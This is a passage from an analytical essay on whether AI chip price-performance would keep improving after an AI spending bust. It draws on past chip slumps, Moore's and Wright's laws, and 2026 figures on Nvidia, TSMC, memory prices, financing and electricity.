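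A 20-month doubling is growth of 1.5 times a year, and a six-month doubling is growth of 4 times a year. Hardware could supply nearly all of the first but only a small part of the second, so the difference has to come mostly from larger budgets and longer runs. A winter before 2010 took little away from the growth of AI compute because money was contributing little to it. (Moravec's account, in which the typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS for thirty years, is bleaker, presumably because milestone systems tended to run on the better machines.)

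### The chip slump of 2001

The slump of 2001 is a much better test, because chip makers themselves lost a large part of their business. The dot-com boom had ended, telecoms companies had built far more network capacity than they could sell, and consumers and businesses were buying fewer computers and other devices. The Register (2001) reported an industry forecast in October that chip sales would fall 32% that year, from a record $204 billion to about $139 billion. The final total matched the forecast, according to Vision Systems Design's *SIA reports $139 billion in sales for 2001 global chip market*. CIOL's *Global chip sales to recover in 2002* reports a slightly larger fall of 34%, which it describes as twice as deep as the previous worst, in 1985.

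Chip makers also cut their investment. Sales of chip factory equipment fell 41%, from $47.7 billion to $28.1 billion, according to Semiconductor Digest (2002). The research firm Gartner Dataquest estimated that the industry's total capital spending fell 29%, according to Villeneuve. If AI buyers now take about half of the most advanced chip capacity, as 80,000 Hours estimates, halving their orders would leave a quarter of that capacity without buyers. That would be somewhat milder than 2001, though losing all of their orders would be considerably worse.

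Computing on CPUs clearly kept getting cheaper. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) compared several price indexes for microprocessors, and all of them fell rapidly through 2004. In Coyle and Hampton's data, price-performance improved fastest from 2000 to 2005, doubling every year and a half.

Semiconductor prices as a whole fell quickly in the late 1990s and more slowly after 2001. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel (2006), in *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress*, found that profit margins and production costs had both contributed to these swings in the rate of decline. But they found no matching slowdown in the technology itself after 2001. If the same thing happened after an AI bust, price-performance could fall below its trend for some years without any loss in the ability to make better chips.

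The slump was also short. Sales had stopped falling by the fourth quarter of 2001. If Wright's law held exactly and output fell as much as sales did, progress would have slowed by about a third for one year. With a doubling time of 1.5 years, processors would have ended that year about 13% below trend. This probably exaggerates the effect, because part of the fall in sales came from lower prices rather than fewer chips. A 13% gap would be easy to miss in Coyle and Hampton's data, where the prices and speeds of individual chips scatter so widely that the fitted trends explain between 46% and 84% of the variation.

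The processors on sale in 2002 and 2003 came from designs and factories that companies had begun paying for during the boom, so a 41% cut in equipment purchases might not have affected chips until several years later. CPU progress did slow in the middle of the decade. That slowdown has a well-documented physical cause, but its timing means a delayed effect of the 2001 slump can't be fully ruled out.

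The slump of 1985 is consistent with the CPU evidence. Chip sales fell by about 17%, and the decade in which computing got cheaper fastest in Nordhaus's series starts that year. His breakpoints are ten years apart by design, so the match in dates is a coincidence. Still, the chip industry's two worst slumps through 2001 both fell in periods when computers were getting cheaper unusually quickly.

### The cryptocurrency busts

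GPU makers have twice lost cryptocurrency miners as customers, a group they had not planned for. Miners bought graphics cards in huge numbers because mining, like graphics, consists of many simple calculations done in parallel. When cryptocurrency prices crashed in 2018, the miners stopped buying. Nvidia reported that its sales of gaming products in the quarter that ended in January 2019 were 45% lower than a year earlier. Miners stopped buying again in 2022, when prices crashed and Ethereum, the main currency that people mined on graphics cards, switched to a system that needs no mining.

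In these cases a single type of customer left while the rest of the economy carried on, so they resemble an AI bust more closely than a recession does. But the price-performance data are too coarse to show much. Epoch AI's dataset ends in 2021, so it covers only the first bust. GPU progress did slow after 2015 in Coyle and Hampton's estimates, but they chose that breakpoint in advance, and it comes three years before the crash.

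The comparison with AI companies is also limited because Nvidia had designed the miners' cards for gamers, who were still there when the miners left. Miners had pushed shop prices far above the official ones and then sold their used cards cheaply, so buyers who still had money could get more computing per dollar right after the bust, whether or not the technology was improving. An AI bust might put used AI chips on the market in the same way, but a glut of old chips lowers the price only once and doesn't help produce a better generation.

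### The end of Dennard scaling

The clearest break in the modern record had nothing to do with a downturn. For decades, engineers could shrink transistors without making chips hotter, a regularity called Dennard scaling. If they made a transistor k times smaller in each dimension and lowered its voltage by the same factor, it used 1/k² as much power. They could then fit k² as many transistors into the same area, so the power used per unit of area did not change:

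k² × 1/k² = 1.

Each transistor could also switch about k times faster. Smaller transistors therefore let a chip hold more of them and run them faster without using more electricity or producing more heat.

This ended around 2004. Voltages had become so low that lowering them further would have let too much current leak through transistors that were supposed to be off. Engineers could still fit more transistors on a chip, but they could no longer run all of them faster without overheating it, so clock speeds stopped rising. They responded by putting several processor cores on each chip, which works well for tasks that can be split into parallel parts and much less well for the rest. In Coyle and Hampton's benchmarks, single-task speed began to improve more slowly around 2005, while the number of tasks processors could handle at once kept growing at the old rate for another ten years.

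When progress in CPUs began to slow, the chip industry was recovering from the slump and budgets had not collapsed. If an AI bust had occurred in 2004, forecasters might well have wrongly blamed it for the slowdown. They could make the same mistake after any future bust, since transistors are now much closer to their physical limits.

Progress in the kind of computing that AI uses held up better, because much of it moved to GPUs. GPU price-performance doubled every 2.1 years between 2006 and 2015, a period that included the financial crisis and the recession that followed. GPU makers had developed these chips for graphics, and researchers started to use them widely for machine learning only around 2010. The long-trend view is most convincing here, because a successor technology was ready when the old one ran into trouble, and another industry was paying for it. But AI researchers were lucky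 that video games need the same kind of arithmetic as neural networks.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Past downturns were too short, or involved too little AI money, to show how a long bust would affect computing costs. Forecasters can instead look at what makes computing cheaper. Moore's law ties falling costs to the passage of time and Wright's law ties them to cumulative production, a difference that matters only when production stops growing.

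Gordon Moore's original observation was about the number of transistors on a chip. As a claim about cost, Moore's law makes progress depend on time alone. If c is the cost of a unit and m is the rate of improvement, then

c(t) = c₀e^(−mt).

Wright's law makes progress depend on Q, the total number of units ever produced:

c = BQ^(−w).

Here B is a constant, and w measures how strongly experience reduces cost. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−w).

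In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested Wright's law, Moore's law and several other formulas on 62 technologies, including transistors and beer. For a series of past dates, they fitted each formula to the data up to that date and measured the error in its forecasts. Wright's law was the most accurate, but Moore's law was almost as accurate.

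The reason is a piece of algebra that Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, so that Q = Q₀e^(gt). Putting this into Wright's law gives

c = BQ₀^(−w)e^(−wgt),

which is Moore's law with m = wg. As long as production grows at a constant exponential rate, each law fits the data exactly as well as the other. Nagy and colleagues found that production of nearly all 62 technologies had grown roughly exponentially, and that it rarely fell by much. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, showed that the same equivalence holds when random shocks disturb the trend. A statistician can estimate w precisely only if the growth of production fluctuates a great deal, and in most industries it doesn't.

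Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, forecast the costs of 53 technologies from their past trends alone, and the errors were about as large as their statistical model implied. Trends sometimes broke, but not often enough to make such forecasts useless. These results do little to support the long-trend view over the view that production drives progress. Production was growing steadily too, so the forecasts would have worked equally well if it had been driving everything.

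Their model also has an unwelcome implication for recoveries. They treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t),

where μ is the usual yearly change and n(t) is that year's shock. Shocks accumulate instead of fading. If a slump cost the chip industry a year of progress and the old rate then returned, computing would stay a year behind its former path indefinitely.

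The two laws come apart if production stops growing. Before the freeze, production per year is gQ₀. If it stays at that level, cumulative production rises in a straight line:

Q(t) = Q₀ + gQ₀t = Q₀(1 + gt).

Its growth rate is then

Q′/Q = g/(1 + gt),

and under Wright's law the cost falls at w times that rate. With g = 0.4, the growth rate after five years is 0.4/(1 + 2) = 0.133, so cost is falling at only a third of its former rate. Under Moore's law it would still be falling at the full rate. A steeper boom makes the slowdown sharper. A product whose output had been tripling every year (g = 1.1) would be down to about 15% of its former rate of progress after five years.

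If production falls to a fraction f of its old level and stays there, the growth rate becomes fg/(1 + fgt), so progress slows immediately and keeps slowing. The next table applies these formulas to a technology whose price-performance had been doubling every 2.46 years, which implies w = 0.70 when g = 0.4. The middle rows show the case where half of the old trend came from time and half from production.

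| What drives progress | What happens to production | Improvement after 5 years | Improvement after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (Moore's law) | Makes no difference | 4.1× | 16.7× |
| Half time, half production | Stops growing | 3.0× | 7.2× |
| Half time, half production | Falls by half | 2.6× | 6.0× |
| Production (Wright's law) | Stops growing | 2.2× | 3.1× |
| Production (Wright's law) | Falls by half | 1.6× | 2.2× |

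If production stops growing but doesn't fall, the laws' predictions differ by a factor of about two after five years and more than five after ten. A laboratory could make up the five-year difference by doubling its budget. A forecaster who expects a short bust rather than a decade of stagnation can therefore almost ignore the choice between the laws.

The calculation treats the amount of production as fixed, and a bust would be more likely to fix the amount of money. Suppose the unit of production is computing power rather than a chip. When spending is flat but each dollar buys more, the output of computing power keeps rising, and experience accumulates faster than in the table. The growth rate of cumulative production becomes

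g/(1 + (1 − w)gt),

which with the same numbers is 63% of its old value after five years instead of a third. (If w = 1, the denominator is always 1 and progress never slows, which is Kurzweil's model with constant spending.) So the answer depends partly on whether engineers learn from making more chips or from making more computing power, and I don't think anyone has settled that.

### Evidence from the Second World War

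During the Second World War, the American government ordered aircraft, ships and weapons because it needed them, whether or not they were getting cheaper. Output rose and then declined, which allows economists to separate the effect of experience on costs from the effect of time, according to an INET Oxford summary of a talk on the subject. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) used a very large collection of wartime data and found that experience and time had contributed roughly equally to the fall in costs.

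That result is the basis for the half-and-half rows in the table. Applied to chips, it means that five years of frozen production would reduce the rate of improvement to about two thirds of its old level. The comparison is imperfect, because workers in wartime bomber factories were new and still learning their jobs, while chip makers depend far more on laboratory research. Still, the finding suggests that a bust would slow improvement without stopping it, since about half of the trend would be independent of production.

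Wright's law may exaggerate what a bust would do. Falling prices attract buyers, so production may grow because costs are falling, and a simple fit would then overstate how much production lowers costs. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite studies of technologies that improved a great deal before companies produced them in quantity. An AI bust also would not freeze all chip production. If phone makers and other customers kept buying more, chip makers would keep gaining experience from their orders.

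### The research behind Moore's law

The research effort needed to keep increasing the number of transistors on a chip has also grown. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb estimated that effort by dividing semiconductor companies' research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. Transistor density had doubled at about the same rate since the early 1970s, but by 2014 sustaining that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers. Each researcher's contribution had shrunk by about 7% a year, which halves it every ten years.

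The research workforce had to grow exponentially to keep Moore's law steady, and chip companies paid for that growth out of rising sales. This is difficult to reconcile with the idea that progress comes simply with time. If research effort had stopped growing, progress would have slowed by about 7% in the first year and fallen to about 70% of its old rate after five years. That slowdown is milder than the one implied by Wright's law with production frozen, and close to what the wartime evidence suggests.

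It also helps explain why the 2001 slump did so little damage. When sales fall by a third in a bad year, research effort need not fall as much, because a chip maker that stops developing its next generation of chips risks losing its market when demand returns. Companies can accept a year or two of poor profits to avoid that, but they would find it much harder to keep hiring more researchers through five or ten years of flat revenue. A bust that long could slow chip progress even if no company cut its research staff.

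## How far chip progress and prices now depend on AI spending

AI laboratories were minor customers of the chip industry during its past slumps, so those slumps can't show how the industry would manage without them now. In the quarter to 30 October 2016, Nvidia earned $240 million from data centres (Fox Business, *NVIDIA Corp. Earnings*), about 12% of its total revenue of $2.00 billion (NVIDIA, 2016). In the quarter to 25 October 2026, data centres supplied 93% of its revenue, or $107.6 billion out of $115.8 billion, according to figures Nvidia published in November.

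### Who pays for chips and chip factories

Nvidia's other sales, to gamers and car makers for example, have grown too, from about $1.8 billion to $8.2 billion a quarter. But its operating expenses, which include the cost of designing new chips, have reached $9.2 billion a quarter. Without data centres, Nvidia couldn't pay for its present level of research even if its remaining products cost nothing to make. (Data centres also run websites and scientific simulations, so 93% overstates AI's share, though probably not by much.)

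TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, is less dependent on AI spending. High-performance computing, a broader category than AI, brought in 68% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and smartphones 21%, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. A year earlier the shares were 57% and 30%, Dünya's *TSMC kârda rekor kırdı* reports. TSMC's total revenue grew 41% in dollars over that year, to $46.7 billion. Phone makers therefore paid it about the same as before, just under $10 billion a quarter, while high-performance computing supplied about 95% of the growth.

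TSMC also spent $13.8 billion on buildings and equipment in that quarter. Its revenue from everything except high-performance computing was about $15 billion, which would have covered that spending but left almost nothing to run its existing factories. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that TSMC plans capital spending of $60 billion to $64 billion for 2026, and that analysts expect $75 billion on average for 2027. The company has nearly 25 construction projects under way, including an extra factory in Tainan for its 3-nanometre process, which it added because customers wanted more of those chips than it could make.

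Other chip makers are also investing heavily. SEMI (2026), the trade association for chip-making equipment, reports that third-quarter equipment sales rose 45% from a year earlier to $48.8 billion, which it attributes to AI and high-performance computing. In July, SEMI (2026) forecast sales of $165.9 billion for 2026 and $229 billion for 2028. If sales fell 41% from that 2028 level, as they did in 2001, they would return to roughly their 2025 level. That would be a terrible year for equipment makers, but chip makers would still be adding a lot of capacity.

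Who pays for research into new manufacturing processes is less clear. TSMC's next major process, A14, should enter trial production in 2027 and volume production in 2028. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, says more customers are involved in developing it than were involved in developing the 2-nanometre process at the same stage. TSMC makes chips for Apple as well as for Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). But phone makers alone might not order enough to finance the process after A14 on the same schedule.

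World chip sales reached $517.7 billion in the third quarter, 24.1% more than in the second (Chen, 2026, *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter*). The table gives the December forecast by World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), an industry body, as reported in Libnanews' *Semi-conducteurs : WSTS prévoit 2 600 milliards de dollars de ventes en 2027* (2026). Logic chips include AI accelerators, the processors that do most of the computing in AI data centres.

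| Sales, in billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 230 | 1,023 | 1,535 |
| Logic | 300 | 465 | 691 |
| All other chips | 266 | 315 | 373 |
| Total | 796 | 1,803 | 2,599 |

Memory and logic account for 95% of the growth in 2026. Sales of the chips that AI needs least are growing more slowly. 聯合新聞網's *WSTS 估明年全球半導體產值將突破2.5兆美元* (2026) gives forecasts of 11% growth for optical components and about 1% for sensors. But WSTS sorts chips by type, not by buyer, so AI's share of the total is uncertain. Nvidia's data-centre revenue equals about a fifth of world chip sales. That fraction excludes other designers' AI chips but includes complete systems containing memory made by other companies.

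A year earlier, just a month before 2026 began, WSTS (2025) had forecast sales of $975 billion for 2026, including $295 billion for memory. The forecast was too low by nearly half, so forecasts for 2028 deserve very little confidence.

### Price-performance since 2023

Nvidia and TSMC would clearly be much smaller without AI. It doesn't follow that AI money has made chips improve faster. Epoch AI measures the improvement by adding up the processing power of all the AI chips sold in a quarter and dividing by what buyers paid for them:

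performance per dollar = Σ(performance × units sold) / Σ(price × units sold).

The sums cover 24 types of chip. Performance is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip doesn't rate higher just for working with shorter numbers. Prices are in constant 2025 dollars. Nvidia's chips are priced at roughly what customers paid, and the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves are priced at roughly what the two companies paid their manufacturing partners.

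On this measure, a dollar bought 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. Fitting an exponential to the quarterly figures gives a growth rate of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, which means a doubling every 1.4 to 2.3 years. But price-performance grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as customers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which accounted for 79% of spending in the dataset by the last quarter of 2025.

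Almost all the improvement came from new designs. The H100's performance per dollar rose by about 25% between early 2023 and the end of 2025, when the GB300, a Blackwell chip, offered 2.3 times as much per dollar as the H100. Epoch AI's data hold the price of most chips fixed after launch, which exaggerates the contrast. If Nvidia postponed a generation by a year, buyers would therefore see very little progress that year unless it also cut prices.

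Epoch AI also compares the GB300 with the P100, an Nvidia chip from 2016. The newer chip costs about 5.5 times as much and is roughly 200 times as powerful, so it delivers 37 times as much computing power per dollar. That is an average improvement of 49% a year over nine years, the same as the rate since 2023. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew about two hundredfold over the same period, so progress should have sped up greatly if it were proportional to AI spending.

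The lack of any obvious acceleration across two chips is weak evidence against the view that chip progress depends on AI spending. But that view could still be right. Research on Moore's law suggests that each improvement is harder to find than the last, so chip designers may have needed far more money just to maintain the old pace. If so, a bust would slow progress even though the boom didn't speed it up.

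The series ends in 2025 because Epoch AI's sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete. It therefore leaves out the largest price change of the boom, which was an increase.

### The memory shortage of 2026

Every computer and phone contains DRAM, the fast working memory that holds data while a processor uses it. AI accelerators use an expensive stacked kind called high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. DRAM makers' revenue rose 369% in a year, to nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. A gigabit now costs about $2, up from 20 to 30 cents. At the peak of the previous memory boom, in 2018, it cost about $1 in server modules.

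Makers shipped only slightly more DRAM. The usual figure, 4%, is growth over the previous quarter (IT之家, *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元*, 2026), so it can't be compared directly with the yearly jump in revenue. Flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, is easier to compare. Choi's *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (2026) reports that flash revenue rose about 400% in a year from 14% more bits. Each bit therefore cost about 4.4 times as much (5 / 1.14).

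The shortage spread beyond HBM because AI systems now need a lot of ordinary memory. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, rely more on CPUs, which use standard DRAM. IT之家 reports that data centres used to have four GPUs for every CPU and now have two, and that each CPU socket in Nvidia's newest racks has nearly three times as much DRAM as in the previous generation. HBM revenue almost doubled, but HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell because sales of conventional memory grew even faster. Most of the major new factories won't open until 2028, so phone and PC makers have to bid against data centres for the same output. Phone and PC shipments fell by about 20%, and Samsung's mobile and network division made an operating loss while its memory business earned record profits.

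This is the clearest evidence that the AI cycle affects the price of computing. It also complicates the AI-money view, since more AI spending raised the price of an essential part of every computer.

We can make a rough estimate of how much this cost AI companies. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast in August that capital spending by the major cloud companies would grow 98% in 2026, and that memory would take 47% of it. If memory prices for the year average four times their 2025 level, which is about what the WSTS revenue forecast implies if shipments grow 14%, then the same purchases at 2025 memory prices would have cost

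53% + 47% / 4 ≈ 65%

of the actual bill. The companies paid about 1.5 times as much as they would have without the price rise, which cancels about a year of progress at 49% a year. Measured at 2025 memory prices, their spending grew by only 28% instead of doubling. The biggest buyers may have negotiated better prices than this, so the true loss could be smaller.

TrendForce also expected spending to rise another 50% in 2027, with memory making up 68% of the total. Spending on everything else would then fall by about 9%. However, Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by around 75% over nearly the same period. Part of what Nvidia's customers pay is for memory, but the forecasts are still hard to reconcile, and I suspect TrendForce's memory share is too high.

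TrendForce has since become less sure that prices will keep climbing. In its main scenario, contract prices for conventional DRAM level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from early 2028, Digitec's *Trendforce* (2026) reports. In a more pessimistic scenario, they start falling in late 2027. The manufacturers disagree, and SK hynix expects demand to exceed supply until 2030. But predicting scarcity also helps manufacturers in price negotiations. The chairman of the computer maker Acer has accused them of hyping the shortage to protect their margins, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*.

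### What a bust would do to the price of compute

A bust in AI spending can make computing cheaper for buyers who still have money, because sellers with idle factories and unsold stock accept lower margins. Memory prices can fall especially fast, and in 2022 they collapsed within a few months after the pandemic boom. TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028* reports a forecast by the brokerage GF Securities that memory contract prices could fall by 50% in 2028, within a range of 25% to 75%.

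Nvidia has plenty of room to cut prices. Gross margin is the share of the price left after the cost of making the product, so

price = cost / (1 − margin).

At the present margin of about 75%, a chip that costs $10,000 to make sells for $40,000. At a margin of 50%, it would sell for half that, with no change in technology or production cost. This would improve price-performance by as much as about 1.7 years of the recent trend. If the margin fell only to 59%, its 2016 level, the price would drop by 39%, equivalent to about 1.2 years of that trend.

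Nvidia's production costs might fall too, because they include its suppliers' margins. TSMC's gross margin is 66.4%, and if it fell to 50% while TSMC's costs stayed the same, its prices would fall by about a third. Companies that design their own chips would gain less from these falling margins. On Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e chip offers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, partly because Google doesn't pay Nvidia's margin.

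Nvidia, by contrast, expects its margin to fall to 71–72% in the quarter to January because it is honouring old prices while its components get more expensive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). It plans to revise prices in the following fiscal year to recover some of the cost.

A price cut happens once, while a lower rate of improvement compounds. Suppose that prices halve at the start of a bust and that price-performance then grows at a logarithmic rate r′ instead of the old rate r. Buyers are ahead of the old path until

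t = ln 2 / (r − r′).

With r = ln 1.49 = 0.399, this gives:

| Rate of improvement after the bust | Growth in price-performance | Time until buyers are worse off than on the old path |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of the old rate | 35% a year | 7.0 years |
| Two thirds | 30% a year | 5.2 years |
| Half | 22% a year | 3.5 years |
| No improvement at all | 0% | 1.7 years |

The first row shows what Kurzweil's model predicts if AI buyers account for half of spending on computing and halve their budgets. The second shows roughly what it predicts if their share is 68%, the highest share TSMC's figures could support. So unless progress stops almost completely, a buyer with a fixed budget could be better off for several years. But the table assumes that margins stay low, and they would probably recover with demand. A short bust might leave buyers with a year or two of cheap chips, followed by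 a permanent lag of a few months.

AI laboratories wouldn't have fixed budgets. If their budgets and compute prices both halved, they could keep buying the same amount of compute each year. But they would be buying far less than if the boom had continued, because the compute sold each year was more than tripling during the boom.

### Spending plans and their strains

JPMorgan's strategists expect AI-related capital spending to nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027 and then level off in 2028, Bloomberg reports. They estimate that the data centres built from 2027 to 2031 will cost $7 trillion, an average of $1.4 trillion a year, so they are in effect forecasting that spending will stay at its 2027 level. For 2027, Goldman Sachs expects the hyperscalers' AI spending to rise 50% to $1.2 trillion, while Entext, a London research firm, expects growth to slow to around 25%.

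If spending levelled off rather than collapsed, the compute bought each year would grow only through better price-performance. The strategists also expect a quarter in late 2027 or early 2028 when the outlook for the next quarter's spending is flat, but they don't claim to know how investors would react.

Companies are already struggling to pay for this growth out of their own cash. Moody's estimates, reported in Key4biz's *Investimenti AI a oltre 1.000 miliardi di dollari nel 2027* (2026), that the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave generated $644 billion in cash after dividends in the twelve months to June 2026 and will spend more than $800 billion in calendar year 2026. The two periods overlap by only half a year, so if cash flow has kept growing, the real gap is smaller than it looks. The five hyperscalers also had about $770 billion of debt in mid-2026, by Moody's adjusted measure, and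 $2.8 trillion of further commitments that this measure mostly leaves out. Moody's thinks most of them can still take on more debt.

JPMorgan expects investment-grade bond sales for AI to rise from $368 billion in 2026 to $450 billion in 2027, and warns that debt markets are approaching their capacity at that scale. Chips will also account for a growing share of the borrowing. The bank's strategists say that by 2031 companies could need four times as much financing for processors as for the powered buildings around them. That would make lenders more exposed to a fall in chip prices, because a new generation of chips reduces the value of old chips much more than the value of buildings.

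Investors started to object to AI spending in October. *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 13% after its results of 28 October. Its revenue had grown 25%, but it had spent $51.4 billion on capital expenditure in the quarter and its free cash flow was minus $9 billion. In late November, shares in the server maker HPE fell 16.3% after it raised its revenue outlook, and those of its rival Dell fell 7.2% despite Dell raising its forecasts for the third time that year, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*.

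Meanwhile, orders were at record levels. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the quarter to January, and it raised its growth forecast for the following fiscal year from 70% to 75%. The Japanese bank Nomura sees a 75% chance that the spending race will continue, The Straits Times reports. Investors' doubts about returns could still be right despite rising sales, because companies placed many of those orders before borrowing became so expensive.

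Borrowing costs have risen most for the "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI chips and rely heavily on debt. The yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 reached almost 18%. At that rate, a neocloud that borrowed $1 billion to buy chips would pay about $180 million a year in interest. The cost of insuring against default hit records for CoreWeave, Oracle, SpaceX and Alphabet.

Nvidia's fastest-growing business is data-centre sales to customers other than hyperscalers, such as neoclouds and industrial companies. These sales rose 195% in a year to $47.5 billion, while sales to hyperscalers rose 71% to $60.1 billion. Nvidia helps to finance some of this demand. According to Tom's Hardware, it could owe up to $118 billion under guarantees, including $105 billion of credit support for a campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI. In a bust, it might have to pay out on these guarantees while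 its sales were falling, which would hurt its research budget more than the fall in sales alone.

### How purchase commitments delay a bust

Zavier Wong, a market analyst at the brokerage eToro, told the news agency AFP that chip makers would quickly feel any slowdown in spending by the biggest buyers, The Straits Times reports. Their share prices certainly would. Production would react more slowly, because customers have already contracted for so much of it. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity more than tripled in six months, from $119 billion to $390 billion, mainly through long-term contracts for memory in the latest quarter. They fall due as follows:

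| Nvidia's fiscal year | Commitments due |
|---|---|
| Remainder of fiscal 2027 (to late January 2027) | $69 billion |
| Fiscal 2028 | $203 billion |
| Fiscal 2029 | $92 billion |
| Fiscal 2030 and later | $26 billion |

Memory makers have similar contracts with their customers. SK hynix has signed agreements with 14 major customers that cover at least half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in Q3 2026* (2026). Kioxia, a Japanese flash memory maker, has allocated all of its 2027 output and more than half of its 2028 shipments.

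If AI companies cut their chip orders sharply in early 2027, compute would probably get cheaper almost immediately, but its improvement wouldn't slow much until around 2030. Nvidia would still owe its suppliers $203 billion over the following year, so the suppliers would keep producing and gaining the experience that lowers costs under Wright's law. Nvidia would take most of the initial loss and would probably cut prices to sell the chips it had agreed to make. Suppliers wouldn't have a strong reason to postpone factories and research until their revenue dropped, as the contracts ran out in 2028 and 2029. Those delays would affect chips due to reach customers some years later.

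Nvidia could be left with tens of billions of dollars of components it didn't need even if its sales only stopped growing. At the revenue and margin it expects for the quarter to January, it uses about $37 billion of goods and services a quarter to make its products, or $148 billion a year. It has committed to spend $203 billion, though some of that may pay for capacity it will use later.

The contracts protect suppliers less than their totals would lead one to expect. Nearly half of DRAM purchases fall under agreements with price caps, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026). A cap limits how much a buyer pays in a shortage but doesn't guarantee the seller a good price in a glut. A supplier may also agree to renegotiate with a customer it hopes to keep, and a bankrupt neocloud can't honour its contracts.

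Long commitments can also deepen the eventual fall in prices. Data centres opening in 2027 took two or three years to plan, and JPMorgan's strategists say that money raised in 2027 will pay for spending in 2028. Memory makers' new factories and TSMC's extra plant in Tainan should start production around 2028. If spending levels off then, as JPMorgan expects, the new supply will arrive just as demand stops growing. Nvidia is adding to the risk by suggesting it could give suppliers prepayments or other financial help to expand faster.

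### What would settle the dispute

Both the long-trend view and the AI-money view predict cheaper chips after a bust, so a fall in prices wouldn't settle whether AI money drives progress. Performance per dollar of production cost would be a better test, because Nvidia's margin doesn't affect it and it would show whether the technology itself was still improving. If it kept growing at about the old rate for several years after AI orders had fallen, the long-trend view would be much more plausible.

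The timing of new manufacturing processes would also be useful evidence. TSMC plans to bring A14 into volume production in 2028 and to adopt the next generation of lithography machines in 2030. A bust in 2027 would come too late to affect A14 much, since its development is nearly done. The 2030 plan is a better test because TSMC would still be deciding how much to spend on it after AI orders had dropped.

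It would also help to see who buys the capacity that AI companies give up. Phone makers' payments to TSMC have stayed flat during the boom, either because they don't want more advanced chips or because AI companies outbid them. If those payments rose once AI companies withdrew, phone makers could plausibly finance part of the next generation of chips. The only case so far is small and doesn't help, because both groups involved were AI buyers. According to Digitec, Chinese cloud companies cut their orders for server memory in late 2026, and North American cloud companies took most of what they gave up.

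Even with the right data, an answer would take years. From three years of quarterly figures, Epoch AI estimated a rate of 49% a year, with an interval of 36% to 66%. With an equally wide interval on a logarithmic scale, analysts could just about distinguish a slowdown to 30% a year from the old trend, but they could easily miss a slowdown to 35%. If contracts delayed the effect of a 2027 bust until around 2030, analysts would be unlikely to have a reliable answer before 2033.

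## Whether electricity supply would keep growing without AI

AI companies have become the chip industry's most important customers, but they still use very little of the world's electricity. Utilities in most countries would therefore keep adding power stations through an AI bust. The new supply would only partly help an AI laboratory, which needs electricity at one site, at every hour, and within a few years of deciding to build.

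### Generation and firm power

Analysts measure annual electricity use in terawatt-hours (TWh). One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours, and a site drawing one gigawatt continuously would use 8.76 TWh in a year. Besides enough electricity over the year, a data centre needs firm power, meaning power that is reliably available at any hour. This requires generators or batteries that can supply power at night, transmission lines with spare capacity, a substation with large transformers, and permission to connect to the grid.

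A country can have plenty of electricity over a year and still lack firm power where a company wants to build. World solar output is growing by about 600 TWh a year, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026). That is more than all the world's data centres use. But solar farms produce nothing at night, and one in western China can't supply a data centre in Virginia.

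Peak power and annual energy use can also give quite different impressions of how much electricity AI uses. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment. Running them at full power all year would use 263 TWh. The IEA's projections imply that AI-focused data centres used only about 155 TWh in 2025, partly because many of the chips arrived late in the year and partly because servers rarely draw their maximum power, though the grid must still be able to supply it.

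### How much of the world's growth comes from data centres

Data centres of all kinds used around 415 TWh in 2024, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, and 485 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The 2025 figure was 1.7% of world demand, which was 28,600 TWh. These are estimates, since many operators publish no data. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* compares the IEA's 485 TWh with a higher estimate of 788 TWh, which includes cryptocurrency mining and would still be less than 3% of world demand.

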